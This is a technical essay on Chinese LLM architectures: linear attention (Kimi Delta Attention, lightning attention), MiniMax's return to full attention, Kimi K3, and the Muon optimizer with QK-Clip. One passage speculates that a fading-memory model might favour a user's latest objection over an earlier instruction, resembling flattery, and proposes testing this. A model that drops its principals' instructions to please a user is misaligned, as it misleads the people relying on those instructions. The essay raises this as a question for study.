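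*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Moonshot's report on its hybrid design, derives the delta rule by treating S as a tiny model that should turn each key k into its value v. If the error is ½|Sk − v|², its gradient with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ, and subtracting β times that gradient from S gives the rule. So the layer updates its memory with a small learning step for every token it reads, even though the finished model's weights stay fixed. Plain linear attention corresponds to an objective that rewards a stronger match between Sk and v without limit, so its update has no term for erasing what S already holds.

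The delta rule erases only what the current key retrieves, so outdated material under other keys can stay indefinitely. A design called Gated DeltaNet therefore multiplies the whole memory by a number α between 0 and 1 at every step. If α stays at 0.99, about 37% of an entry remains after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. The model computes α from the current token, so it can learn to forget quickly when the subject changes and slowly otherwise.

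Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), replaces that one number with 128, one for each component of the key:

fade: S′ = Sₜ₋₁ · Diag(αₜ)

correct: Sₜ = S′ + βₜ(vₜ − S′kₜ)kₜᵀ

Diag(αₜ) is a matrix with the 128 rates on its diagonal, so each column of S fades at its own speed. One column can hold its contents for a whole document while another clears within a few tokens. If all 128 rates are equal, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). The write strength β is still a single number for the whole head. *FG²-GDN* (2026) also varies β by component and reports a separate benefit in models with 1.3 billion parameters.

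Such a memory has difficulty keeping instructions over a long conversation. For half of an entry to survive 128,000 tokens, its columns must keep about 99.9995% of their contents at each token, and later writes under similar keys must not overwrite it. A model can learn rates that close to 1, but training will favour them only where they help the model predict text or earn reward. It might favour them for the law firm's rule against naming clients, since so much of the later conversation depends on that rule.

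Moonshot tested KDA in very small models, with two layers of two heads each, on three artificial tasks: repeating a string of random tokens backwards, recalling the values that belong to several keys, and tracking the contents of 64 stacks. KDA did at least as well as Gated DeltaNet at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba2, an earlier design that fades its memory but has no delta rule, failed all three tasks. However, *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that the linear layers that work best on their own are not necessarily the best ones to combine with ordinary attention.

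### MiniMax's lightning attention

MiniMax brought linear attention to a very large model in January 2025. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes a network of 456 billion parameters and 80 layers, in which one layer of ordinary attention follows every seven of "lightning attention", a fast implementation of linear attention without the delta rule.

Lightning attention is fast because it cuts the text into blocks, or tiles. A naive version of linear attention processes tokens one at a time, because each token's result depends on the memory left by the previous token. This is slow, because AI chips are fast only when they multiply large matrices. Lightning attention handles each block in two parts. For the tokens inside the block, it compares queries with keys directly, as ordinary attention does but without the exponential. For everything before the block, it applies the stored memory to all the block's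 queries in a single multiplication. It then adds the two results and writes the whole block into the memory. The output is the same as that of the step-by-step version, apart from rounding.

According to codepointer's blog post *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot's software for KDA uses the same idea with blocks of 16 tokens, which reduces a million steps to 62,500. The delta rule makes this harder because each token's correction to the memory depends on the corrections from the tokens just before it. Moonshot's method computes all the corrections in a block together by solving a small system of linear equations.

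The savings matter most when a model reasons at length before it answers. MiniMax's reasoning model M1, from June 2025, has the same architecture as MiniMax-01. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) estimates that M1 needs about 25% as much computation as DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. M1 activates more parameters per token than R1 (46 billion versus 37 billion), so the saving must come from attention.

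MiniMax kept some ordinary attention because models with only linear layers could not reliably retrieve specific items from the text. Surprisingly, it also found that the hybrid was better at retrieval than a model with ordinary attention throughout. *MiniMax-01* attributes this to capacity. Written as a running sum, ordinary attention carries about d numbers from one token to the next, where d is the width of the model. Lightning attention carries the much larger d²/h, approximately, where h is the number of heads. But this comparison leaves out the cache of keys and values, from which ordinary attention recomputes its sum for every query, so it never has to fit the text into d numbers. *MiniMax-01* itself gives the lack of this recomputation as the reason linear models retain their input poorly.

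### Back to full attention

MiniMax's next generation, M2, came out in October 2025 with full attention in all 62 layers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains that the company had found no variant that used less compute and still reliably matched full attention in real use across reasoning, coding and agent tasks.

The main difficulty was measuring what the hybrids lost compared with full attention. During the development of MiniMax-01, they appeared to match it on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and long documents. At larger scale, however, they showed clear weaknesses in complex multi-hop reasoning, where a model must combine facts from different places. MiniMax designed substitute tests to reveal the problem in small models, but did not trust them to predict results at larger scales or on new kinds of task. It also found that architectures interact unpredictably with the data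 and the training recipe, and these effects were too large for it to judge an architecture in isolation.

Linear attention also had practical problems. Its software was less mature, memory speed limited many of the designs even during training, and the running memory was sensitive to low-precision storage. Standard tools didn't support reusing the stored state when several requests begin with the same text, and this reuse saves a lot of money with agents.

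The paper gives no scores for the multi-hop weakness of the lightning hybrids. Its scores are for a different substitute, sliding-window attention, in which some layers attend only to the most recent stretch of text. MiniMax continued pretraining models at the scale of M2 with various mixtures of window and full attention, then compared them with a full-attention baseline. The two scored about the same on general knowledge (85.6 and 85.5) and identically on mathematics. In finding the most common words in a text, both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the baseline scored 90 and the window version 72. In translating a rare language using reference material in the prompt, the score in one direction fell from 44.8 to 27.2.

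After the same fine-tuning, the window version did better on some tests and worse on others. It scored 27.2 against 23.1 on a test of following precise instructions. On simulated customer service, where an agent has to apply a company's policies, it scored higher for a shop (67.5 against 62.3) but much lower for a telephone company (21.0 against 32.5). MiniMax reports no repeated training runs, so some of these gaps may be chance. Still, two models with equal scores on the usual benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics differed by more than 11 points on a task closer to everyday conduct.

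MiniMax expected that longer texts would make it necessary to use attention that takes less compute. Its later models do use such attention, but not a running memory. MiniMax introduced its own sparse attention with M3. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reported the release of its newest model, M4, on 4 December. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and activates 66 billion of them per token. All 68 of its attention layers select blocks of earlier text to process, which makes M4 more similar to DeepSeek's models than to MiniMax-01.

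According to MiniMax, the new version needs a quarter as much cache per token as its predecessor and generates text eight times as fast. The company wanted to rely less on the fast memory attached to AI chips, which is scarce in China. M4 keeps most of its cache on solid-state disks and predicts which blocks a layer will need while the previous layer is still computing. Every token's keys and values therefore remain stored, and a layer misses an old instruction only if it isn't in the selected blocks.

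### Kimi Linear against full attention

Moonshot published Kimi Linear in the same month as M2 and came to the opposite conclusion. The model has 48 billion parameters and activates 3 billion per token. Three KDA layers alternate with one layer of MLA, DeepSeek's compressed form of full attention. Only the MLA layers need a cache that grows with the text, so the cache is up to 75% smaller, and at a million tokens the model generates text up to six times as fast. The hybrid has no speed advantage when reading prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but it reads a million-token prompt 2.9 times as fast.

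To choose the ratio of KDA to MLA layers, Moonshot trained small models with the same amount of computation and compared their perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. It was lowest, at 5.65, with three KDA layers per MLA layer. It was 5.66 with one, 5.70 with seven, 5.82 with fifteen, and 5.77 with full attention alone.

The losses at ratios of three and one differ by only about 0.002. Changing the random seed alone gave a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the 300-million-parameter model of *Pre-training under infinite compute*, so the choice between those two ratios rests on efficiency. The three-to-one hybrid's loss is about 0.021 lower than full attention's, or 1.8 standard errors for a difference between single runs with that much noise. That would be weak evidence by itself, but Moonshot repeated the comparison at five model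 sizes, and the fitted curves again favoured the hybrid. Moonshot had tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for KDA, which if anything put the hybrid at a disadvantage.

Moonshot then trained three large models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same optimizer and number of parameters. One used MLA in every layer, one combined MLA with Gated DeltaNet, and the third was Kimi Linear. Moonshot fine-tuned all three the same way. The table gives some of the scores reported in *Kimi Linear*.

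| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard general knowledge), before fine-tuning | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH, before fine-tuning | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| EvalPlus (short programs), after fine-tuning | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| RULER (retrieval, 128K tokens) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
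| Frames (questions across several documents) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear wins most of these comparisons, although the report's abstract claims it wins all of them. It also improved faster than the full-attention model when Moonshot trained both with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. The results come from single training runs, and most of the gaps are no larger than the 2–4% that Allen-Zhu attributed to chance in smaller models. But it would be odd for chance to favour one design on so many tests.

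The advantage on long texts also depends on a second change. Moonshot's MLA layers omit the rotations that normally mark word order. The KDA layers convey order instead, which they can do because older entries have faded more. A version of Kimi Linear that kept the rotations averaged 51.8 on long texts, slightly below full attention, so the gain in the table comes from combining KDA with MLA layers that have no rotations.

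The two long-text benchmarks on which Kimi Linear lost to full attention, Frames and LongBench V2, both require reasoning over long material as well as retrieval. Both losses are under 2 points, so they may be noise, but they fit the weakness that MiniMax described. Allen-Zhu reported some independent evidence for this weakness in November 2026. None of the several kinds of hybrid Allen-Zhu trained, including ones that alternate linear layers with attention, did two-hop reasoning reliably. Allen-Zhu published only this outcome, not the runs, so it is hard to tell how far the hybrids fell short.

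The same work found that linear layers retrieve stated facts less reliably than a transformer of the same size, even in text of only about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy scores could not show whether the fact failed to enter the memory or the layer failed to read it back.

Moonshot compared two assistants with the same data, optimizer and fine-tuning but different attention, which is close to the experiment needed to isolate architecture as a cause of behaviour. It measured only their abilities, but it would also have been worth testing how they weigh old text against new. Kimi Linear gets its information about order from layers in which older tokens have usually faded more than recent ones. A model built this way might give a user's latest objection more weight than an instruction from the start of the conversation, and an evaluator could mistake the result for flattery. This is speculation, since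 training could also teach the model to compensate. Testing it would have taken little extra work: a standard flattery test on both assistants, with the objection placed at different distances from the original instruction.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, is a scaled-up Kimi Linear with 58 times as many parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and a context window of a million tokens. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use gated MLA. Every three KDA layers are followed by one MLA layer, and there is one extra MLA layer at the end. The gate in each MLA layer multiplies the output of attention by learned factors between 0 and 1, so the layer can scale down what it has retrieved.

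K3 also limits how fast the running memory can fade. At least 0.7% of a column of the memory always survives a single token, whereas in Kimi Linear one token could reduce a column to almost nothing. K3 has this limit because very small retention rates fall outside the range that the hardware's fast, low-precision arithmetic can handle safely.

According to codepointer, all the KDA layers together take about 232 MB per conversation, regardless of its length, while the MLA layers add 27,648 bytes for each token. A million-token conversation therefore needs about 28 GB, compared with 107 GB if all 93 layers used MLA. Below about 2,900 tokens, the hybrid takes more memory than the all-MLA version would, because the KDA layers use their full 232 MB from the first token.

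DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a smaller model, stores only 890 bytes per token, about a thirtieth of K3's figure. K3's larger cache supports 24 layers that read the entire text without selection. The law firm's rule may fade from the KDA layers, but in the other 24, each new token can still compare its query with every token of the rule. In this respect, K3 protects old instructions better than V4.1-Flash does, although what those layers do with the rule still depends on training. K3's training included long texts with key facts scattered through them, according to Leiphone's article on the technical report, *Kimi K3 发布 47 页技术报告，最有价值的创新点是这些*. Leiphone cautions that being able to process a million-token window does not mean the model can use everything in it without loss.

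Moonshot made a similar change to how information passes from layer to layer. With an ordinary residual connection, layer 80 receives layer 5's contribution mixed with everything added since. K3's "attention residuals" let each layer weight earlier results separately. K3 groups its layers into blocks of about 12, and each layer compares a learned query vector with the results of earlier blocks to set how much of each it uses. The query is the same for every token, but the block results differ, so the mixture can still vary with the text. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use, for a small but consistent improvement.

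In each layer, the feed-forward part has two shared experts and 896 routed experts, from which the router picks 16 per token. To make so many experts practical, K3 halves the width of each token's vector, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, before sending it to the routed experts. It also changes how the router balances their load, because with this many experts DeepSeek's fixed-size adjustments either take too long or overshoot. K3 instead uses a whole batch of scores to calculate the bonus that would give each expert its fair share of tokens. Leiphone notes that a balanced load does not prove that the 896 experts have learned different things.

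Moonshot says K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That figure reflects the architecture, better data and a better training recipe combined, and Leiphone notes that the report does not fully separate out the contribution of attention residuals.

The next release suggests what training can do while the architecture stays fixed. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters and no new pretraining, but much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Its score on a broad index of ability rose from about 44 to about 55, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

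## What does the Muon optimizer do that Adam does not?

An optimizer works only during training, so it can affect behaviour only through the trained weights, whereas the designs described so far are part of the finished model and shape what it computes each time it runs. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, strengthening patterns that AdamW, which handles each weight separately, might hardly act on.

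### AdamW, one weight at a time

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight w. With the settings DeepSeek chose for V4.1-Flash, one training step looks like this, where g is the weight's current gradient:

average the gradient: m = 0.9·m + 0.1·g

average its square: v = 0.95·v + 0.05·g²

update the weight: w = w − η·(m/√v + 0.1·w)

The learning rate η sets the overall size of the step. The term 0.1·w, called weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Both averages start at zero, so the software scales them up during the first steps. It also adds a tiny constant to √v to avoid dividing by zero.

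Dividing by √v cancels the size of the gradient. If a weight's gradient is 5 at every step, m is 5, √v is 5 and their ratio is 1. A gradient of 0.001 at every step also gives a ratio of 1. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v, and the ratio is close to zero. AdamW therefore takes full steps where the gradient is consistent and small ones where it is noisy. It calculates each weight's step separately, ignoring the other weights in the matrix.

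### Muon, one matrix at a time

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx, and its gradient G is a matrix of the same shape. Any such matrix can be written as

G = UΣVᵀ

where V contains a set of input directions at right angles to one another, U contains the matching output directions, and Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which G stretches each direction. Take this gradient:

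| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| Output 2 | 4.95 | 5.05 |

This gradient turns the input (1, 1) into (10, 10) and the input (1, −1) into (0.1, −0.1), so its singular values are 10 and 0.1. It is almost entirely about how the layer should respond when its two inputs rise together, and very little about how it should respond to a difference between them.

On AdamW's first step, m/√v is the sign of each gradient entry. All four entries are positive, so the update is a matrix of ones. That matrix turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) and (1, −1) into (0, 0), so its singular values are 2 and 0, and the update doesn't change how the layer responds to a difference between its inputs. On later steps the averages vary from entry to entry, and AdamW can recover part of the weak direction, though it isn't designed to do so.

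Muon keeps the directions U and V and replaces every singular value with 1. Here the result, UVᵀ, is the identity matrix, which leaves both (1, 1) and (1, −1) unchanged. The update is equally large in both directions, although the gradient was a hundred times weaker in one of them.

A blog post by PyTorch, the project behind a standard software library for training neural networks, reports that gradients in transformers usually resemble this example, with a few large directions dominating. Evening them out amplifies directions that are rare but important. A weak direction can also be noise, and Muon would amplify that too. It gets some protection from averaging the gradient over many steps first, since noise that changes from step to step largely cancels. The full algorithm, with the rescaling that Moonshot later added, is:

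average the gradient: M = 0.95·M + G

orthogonalize: O ≈ UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

update the matrix: W = W − η·(0.2·√max(a, b)·O + 0.1·W)

Here a and b are the numbers of rows and columns in W. In practice Muon orthogonalizes 0.95·M + G instead of M, which gives more weight to the newest gradient. Muon stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two, so it needs half as much memory for these averages.

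The factor 0.2·√max(a, b) corrects for the size of the matrix. The typical entry of an orthogonalized matrix is 1/√max(a, b), which shrinks as the matrix grows. In Kimi K2's experts, whose matrices are 2,048 by 7,168, it is about 0.012. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdamW's steps typically measure 0.2 to 0.4 before multiplication by the learning rate. The correction brings Muon's steps to 0.2 in every matrix, so engineers can reuse a learning rate tuned for AdamW.

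Liu and colleagues also describe both methods as choosing the update that lowers the loss fastest within a limit. Adam roughly limits how much any single weight may change, while Muon limits how much the update may stretch any input. To a first approximation, an update lowers the loss in proportion to the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the gradient. In the example, that sum is 10.1 for Muon's identity matrix and 10 for AdamW's matrix of ones, after that matrix is halved to meet Muon's limit. The weak direction adds only 1% to the progress of a single step, so any large benefit has to build up over many steps.

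### Orthogonalizing without finding the directions

Computing U and V exactly for every matrix at every step would be slow. Muon instead uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, the operation AI chips do fastest. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats one line five times:

X = 3.4445·X − 4.7750·(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X

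If X is UΣVᵀ, then (XXᵀ)X is UΣ³Vᵀ, because the inner copies of U and V cancel. Each pass therefore keeps the directions in U and V unchanged and changes every singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. The table shows how the example's two singular values change with each pass.

| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| After pass 1 | 0.701 | 0.034 |
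| After pass 2 | 1.114 | 0.118 |
| After pass 3 | 0.721 | 0.400 |
| After pass 4 | 1.090 | 1.093 |
| After pass 5 | 0.696 | 0.699 |

The result is about 0.7 times the identity matrix. The textbook version of the iteration brings singular values to exactly 1, but it multiplies small ones by only 1.875 per pass and would leave the weak direction at about 0.23 after five passes. Jordan's coefficients multiply small values by 3.4445 per pass, but the values never settle at 1 and instead end up between roughly 0.7 and 1.2, depending on where they start. Very weak directions still end up below that range, because five passes can enlarge a value at most about 485-fold. Liu and colleagues found that ten passes gave a more accurate result but not a better model.

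### Where AdamW remains

Muon needs a matrix whose directions are meaningful, so it usually trains only the matrices inside the attention and feed-forward layers. Moonshot used AdamW for the token embeddings, the output layer and the weights that rescale vectors between layers. Most versions also use AdamW for biases, which are single lists of numbers. The right division depends on the architecture. For hybrids that mix attention with Mamba, another kind of running-memory layer, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports better results when AdamW trains Mamba's small convolution weights.

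In V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek narrowed AdamW's role further, to training only the rescaling weights, biases and similar small parameters in the language model. AdamW would need two stored averages for every parameter in the model's very large lookup tables for short phrases. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a different optimizer for the token embeddings, the output layer and these tables. It keeps one running average, as Muon does, but instead of orthogonalizing the matrix it rescales the rows and columns in turn, eleven times, until the rows all have about the same typical size, and so do the columns. Each row belongs to one token or phrase, so a rare phrase gets as large an update as a common one when it appears. DeepSeek found this worked better than Adam.

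### From speed records to Moonlight

Keller Jordan, a US-based researcher, and six co-authors introduced Muon in late 2024. Muon's first successes came in public contests to train small networks as fast as possible. According to its page on PyPI, a directory of Python software, Muon cut the record for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip. It also improved the speed record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 1.35.

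Moonshot AI then tried Muon on larger models, and its advantage shrank. The layer outputs and some of the weights kept growing until they exceeded the range in which the 16-bit number format is accurate. Jordan's version had no weight decay, which Liu and colleagues added. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with AdamW, with Muon without weight decay, and with Muon with weight decay. Muon without weight decay learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay ended with the lowest loss of the three. Liu and colleagues also introduced the correction for matrix size.

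Earlier analyses of Muon with weight decay assumed exact orthogonalization and found that it minimizes the loss while keeping the largest singular value of each weight matrix below a limit. In *Convergence of Practical Muon*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that the five-pass version laboratories use heads for points where the gradient of the original loss is zero, as AdamW does. But their proof requires weight decay to be smaller for longer planned runs, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have used a fixed 0.1. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that Muon, as used, favours solutions without very large singular values.

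Liu and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW by training models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They tuned the settings for AdamW and used the same ones for Muon. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the computation AdamW needed. The fitted curves are loss = 2.506·C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608·C^(−0.054) for AdamW, where C is the amount of computation. AdamW's curve is slightly steeper, so the gap narrows with scale. A thousandfold increase in computation would reduce a twofold advantage to about 1.55-fold, though this estimate is rough because it depends on the third decimal of the exponents.

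Moonshot also used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model with a DeepSeek-style mixture of experts, and trained an otherwise identical model with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the two models scored about the same on general knowledge (60.4 for Muon and 60.2 for AdamW on MMLU). The Muon model scored higher on writing short programs (37.2 against 29.3 on HumanEval) and on competition mathematics (19.8 against 16.1), but lower on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (43.2 against 45.3). Each model was trained only once, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Moonshot continued training the Muon version to 5.7 trillion tokens and released it in February 2025.

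### Exploding attention scores

While preparing to train its next Muon model, the 1.04-trillion-parameter Kimi K2, Moonshot trained a test model with 53 billion parameters. Its attention scores, q · k/√d, quickly passed 1,000. When scores are that large, a small relative difference between two tokens' scores gives one token nearly all of a head's attention. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that scores at this level usually lead to sudden jumps in the loss, and occasionally to a training run that never recovers. Moonshot saw the problem more often with Muon than with AdamW.

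Moonshot hypothesizes that this happens because Muon is more likely than Adam to strengthen directions in which a weight matrix is already strong. A typical Adam update concentrates on a few directions, while a Muon update pushes equally in all of them, so some part of it may be more likely to line up with a strong one. Attention makes this worse because each score depends on two matrices, one producing the query and one the key. If the strongest directions of both double, the largest scores can quadruple.

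The usual remedies for growing attention scores did not suit K2. One caps the scores after the layer has computed them, so the underlying products can keep growing. Another normalizes the length of every query and key, but K2 uses MLA, which never rebuilds the full keys when the finished model runs, so they can't be normalized. The difficulty came from the interaction between MLA and Muon, since a laboratory with ordinary attention could have combined Muon with normalized keys.

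Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights themselves. During each training step the software records S, the largest score in each head. If S is above 100, then after the Muon update it computes

γ = 100/S

and multiplies that head's query matrix and key matrix by √γ each. If a head's largest score is 400, γ is 0.25 and both matrices shrink by half, so the same text would now produce a score of about 100. MLA needs one exception, because its heads share a position key, and shrinking that key would disturb heads that have no problem. QK-Clip therefore leaves the shared key alone and multiplies the head's own position query by the full γ. Moonshot calls the combination of Muon, weight decay, the size correction and QK-Clip MuonClip.

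QK-Clip was needed only in the first 70,000 steps of K2's training, when 12.7% of the attention heads exceeded the limit at least once. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a jump in the loss. To check for side effects, Moonshot trained two models of 3 billion parameters, one with plain Muon and one with QK-Clip at a limit of 30, much stricter than K2's. The loss curves were almost the same, and clipping caused no statistically significant drop in test scores. The tests measured ability, so they don't show whether clipping changes which tokens a head learns to attend to.

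### One update per head

The query matrix of an attention layer is a stack of smaller matrices, one for each head. Plain Muon orthogonalizes the update for the whole stack at once, so one head's gradient can affect another head's update. Suppose there are two heads, each with a single row of two weights, and the gradient is (10, 0) for head A and (0.1, 0) for head B. The stacked gradient has only one non-zero singular value. Orthogonalization sets that value to 1 but keeps the 100-to-1 ratio between the rows, so A's update is about (1, 0) and B's is about (0.01, 0). If Muon processes each head separately, both get (1, 0).

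Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University used this head-wise version, under the name Muon Split, in their GLM-5 model in early 2026, after finding that MLA did worse than grouped-query attention. The scores in Neurohive's *GLM-5* suggest that plain Muon was part of the reason. On BBH, grouped-query attention scored 53.3 and MLA 48.9, and splitting the updates raised MLA to 51.8. On HumanEval, the three scores were 38.5, 33.5 and 36.7. About a third of the gap remained on these two tests, although Neurohive concludes that it disappeared. The split version did better than grouped-query attention on general knowledge in both English and Chinese.

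The results of comparing attention designs depend on the optimizer. A laboratory that tested MLA only with plain Muon might have rejected it because of poor results that were partly due to Muon.

Moonshot adopted head-wise Muon for K3, and DeepSeek used it for the queries and keys of V4.1-Flash, where it beat plain Muon. DeepSeek reasons that heads learn different things and so need separate corrections. Leiphone, summarizing a post by Moonshot's Su Jianlin, says the change may not raise scores much by itself, but it stops heads with large gradients from affecting the step sizes of others.

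Orthogonalizing each attention head separately is not always better. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) tested this on a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. The head-wise version learned faster at first, but plain Muon later overtook it, and a version that orthogonalized heads in groups beat both. That model is thousands of times smaller than K3 and has ordinary attention, so the best grouping may well depend on scale and design.

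### What Muon saves and what it costs

Estimates of Muon's advantage vary widely. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) measured a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.4 times for models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, according to a set of study notes titled *Muon*. That is well below the factor of two that Liu and colleagues found at similar sizes, and it shrinks faster as models grow. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* compared the optimizers on two much larger hybrid mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other with 72 billion trained on 1 trillion. Muon still matched or beat AdamW at the standard batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between updates. Muon improved further with larger batches, while AdamW did not. Larger batches let a laboratory spread each step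 over more chips and finish training sooner.

These results all compare the optimizers by how much data or computation they use. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues ran the clearest comparison by time in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (October 2026). They trained two small language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and a 2.7-million-parameter image classifier on two versions of an image dataset. For each optimizer on each task, they tried 23 combinations of settings and picked the best. They then trained five pairs of models per task. Both models in a pair started from the same weights, and the language models in a pair also read the same data in the same order.

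At equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs, five on each of four tasks, which is very unlikely to be chance. Its loss was lower by an average of 4.8% and 7.0% on the two language models and by 11.5% and 26.0% on the two image tasks. At equal training time, Muon still led on images, by about 20% in loss averaged over the run, but AdamW led on language, by 7.0% for the smaller model and 3.4% for the larger. The optimizer took up 56% to 70% of training time with Muon and 6% to 9% with AdamW, so Muon runs processed less than half as much data per second.

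This reversal probably does not apply to large models, because the optimizer runs once per batch and large models train on far bigger batches. For an n by m matrix, where n is the shorter side, five Newton–Schulz passes take about 20n + 10n²/m operations per weight, while ordinary training takes about 6 per weight for each token. The feed-forward matrices of the larger language model are 384 by 1,536, so Newton–Schulz takes 8,640 operations per weight. Training on a batch of 4,096 tokens takes 24,576, so Newton–Schulz adds 35%, before allowing for the inefficiency of small matrices on a large chip. An expert matrix in V4.1-Flash is 2,304 by 5,120, so Newton–Schulz takes about 56,000 operations per weight. Each batch has 100.6 million tokens, of which about 1.6 million pass through any one expert, so training takes about 9.4 million operations per weight and Newton–Schulz adds only 0.6%.

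The overhead in real systems is higher than this because they split each matrix across chips, and Muon needs the whole matrix in one place. *Dion* (2025) points out that an often-quoted overhead of 0.5%, for a 405-billion-parameter model without experts, assumes that chips never duplicate work, but existing software could not avoid duplication. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to fortunate circumstances. The software of the time happened to store most matrices in a way that suited Muon, and Moonshot's method of dividing work among chips spread the optimizer's load with little extra communication. K2's many small experts also kept most of its matrices small. Chinese laboratories had chosen small experts for other reasons, but the choice also gave Muon a lower overhead than it would have in models with very large matrices.

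In good conditions, Muon slows the chips' useful computation by a few per cent, according to measurements from NVIDIA. When a model with K2's architecture was trained on 256 NVIDIA chips, each chip did 1,029 trillion operations per second of useful model computation with Muon, against 1,051 trillion with AdamW, a loss of 2%. For a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on eight chips, the loss was 4%. Even the 1.1-fold speed-up that Wen and colleagues found would more than make up for either loss.

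Muon can also need more tuning. When Akhtar and colleagues simulated a developer who tries only one of the 23 combinations, chosen at random, Muon's expected result was 13.7% worse than its best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten tries, both were within 1% of their best. Liu and colleagues avoided most of this tuning by applying their size correction and reusing AdamW's settings, whereas Akhtar and colleagues tuned a separate learning rate for Muon.

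The savings also depend on using Muon from the start. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the Moonlight twins on the same instruction data with each optimizer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model that used Muon in both stages scored 68.0 and the one that used AdamW in both scored 64.6. The model that switched from AdamW to Muon did worst, at 62.1. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also scored lower when fine-tuned with Muon (85.8) than with Adam (89.8). These are single runs, but they suggest that the choice of optimizer in pretraining affects how the model responds to later training.

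## How far do these designs separate Chinese models from each other and from Western ones?

In 2023, Chinese and Western open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, had much the same design. The first language models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, largely followed Meta's Llama, with full attention in every layer, no experts, and the AdamW optimizer. Optimizers changed more slowly than architectures. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 still used a form of Adam in late 2024, as OpenAI's GPT-3 had in 2020.

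### Who uses what in December 2026

The table shows some of the main open-weight models as of 5 December 2026, with the Chinese ones first. Window attention covers only the most recent tokens. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Gated DeltaNet and Mamba each keep a running memory. A dash means the optimizer is unclear.

| Model | Released | Attention | Experts used per token | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
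| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sept 2026 | Sparse, over compressed entries | Small routed experts plus shared ones | Muon |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | July and Oct 2026 | Three KDA layers to one MLA layer | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared | Muon |
| MiniMax M4 | Dec 2026 | Sparse, by blocks of text | Routed, with 2.4% of parameters active | – |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Dec 2026 | Linear attention mixed with sparse attention | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | Muon in the August preview |
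| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 2026 | MLA with DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5, revised since | Small routed experts, balanced by DeepSeek's method | Muon |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | Window and full attention, alternating | 4 of 32 | AdamW |
| Mistral Large 3 | Dec 2025 | MLA | 4 of 128, plus 1 shared | – |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | Early 2026 | Window and full attention | 4 of 256, plus 1 shared | Muon |
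| Olmo Hybrid (Ai2) | Mar 2026 | Three Gated DeltaNet layers to one of full attention | None | AdamW |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Apr 2026 | Window and full attention | None | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June 2026 | Mamba with some full attention | Routed, working on shortened vectors | AdamW |

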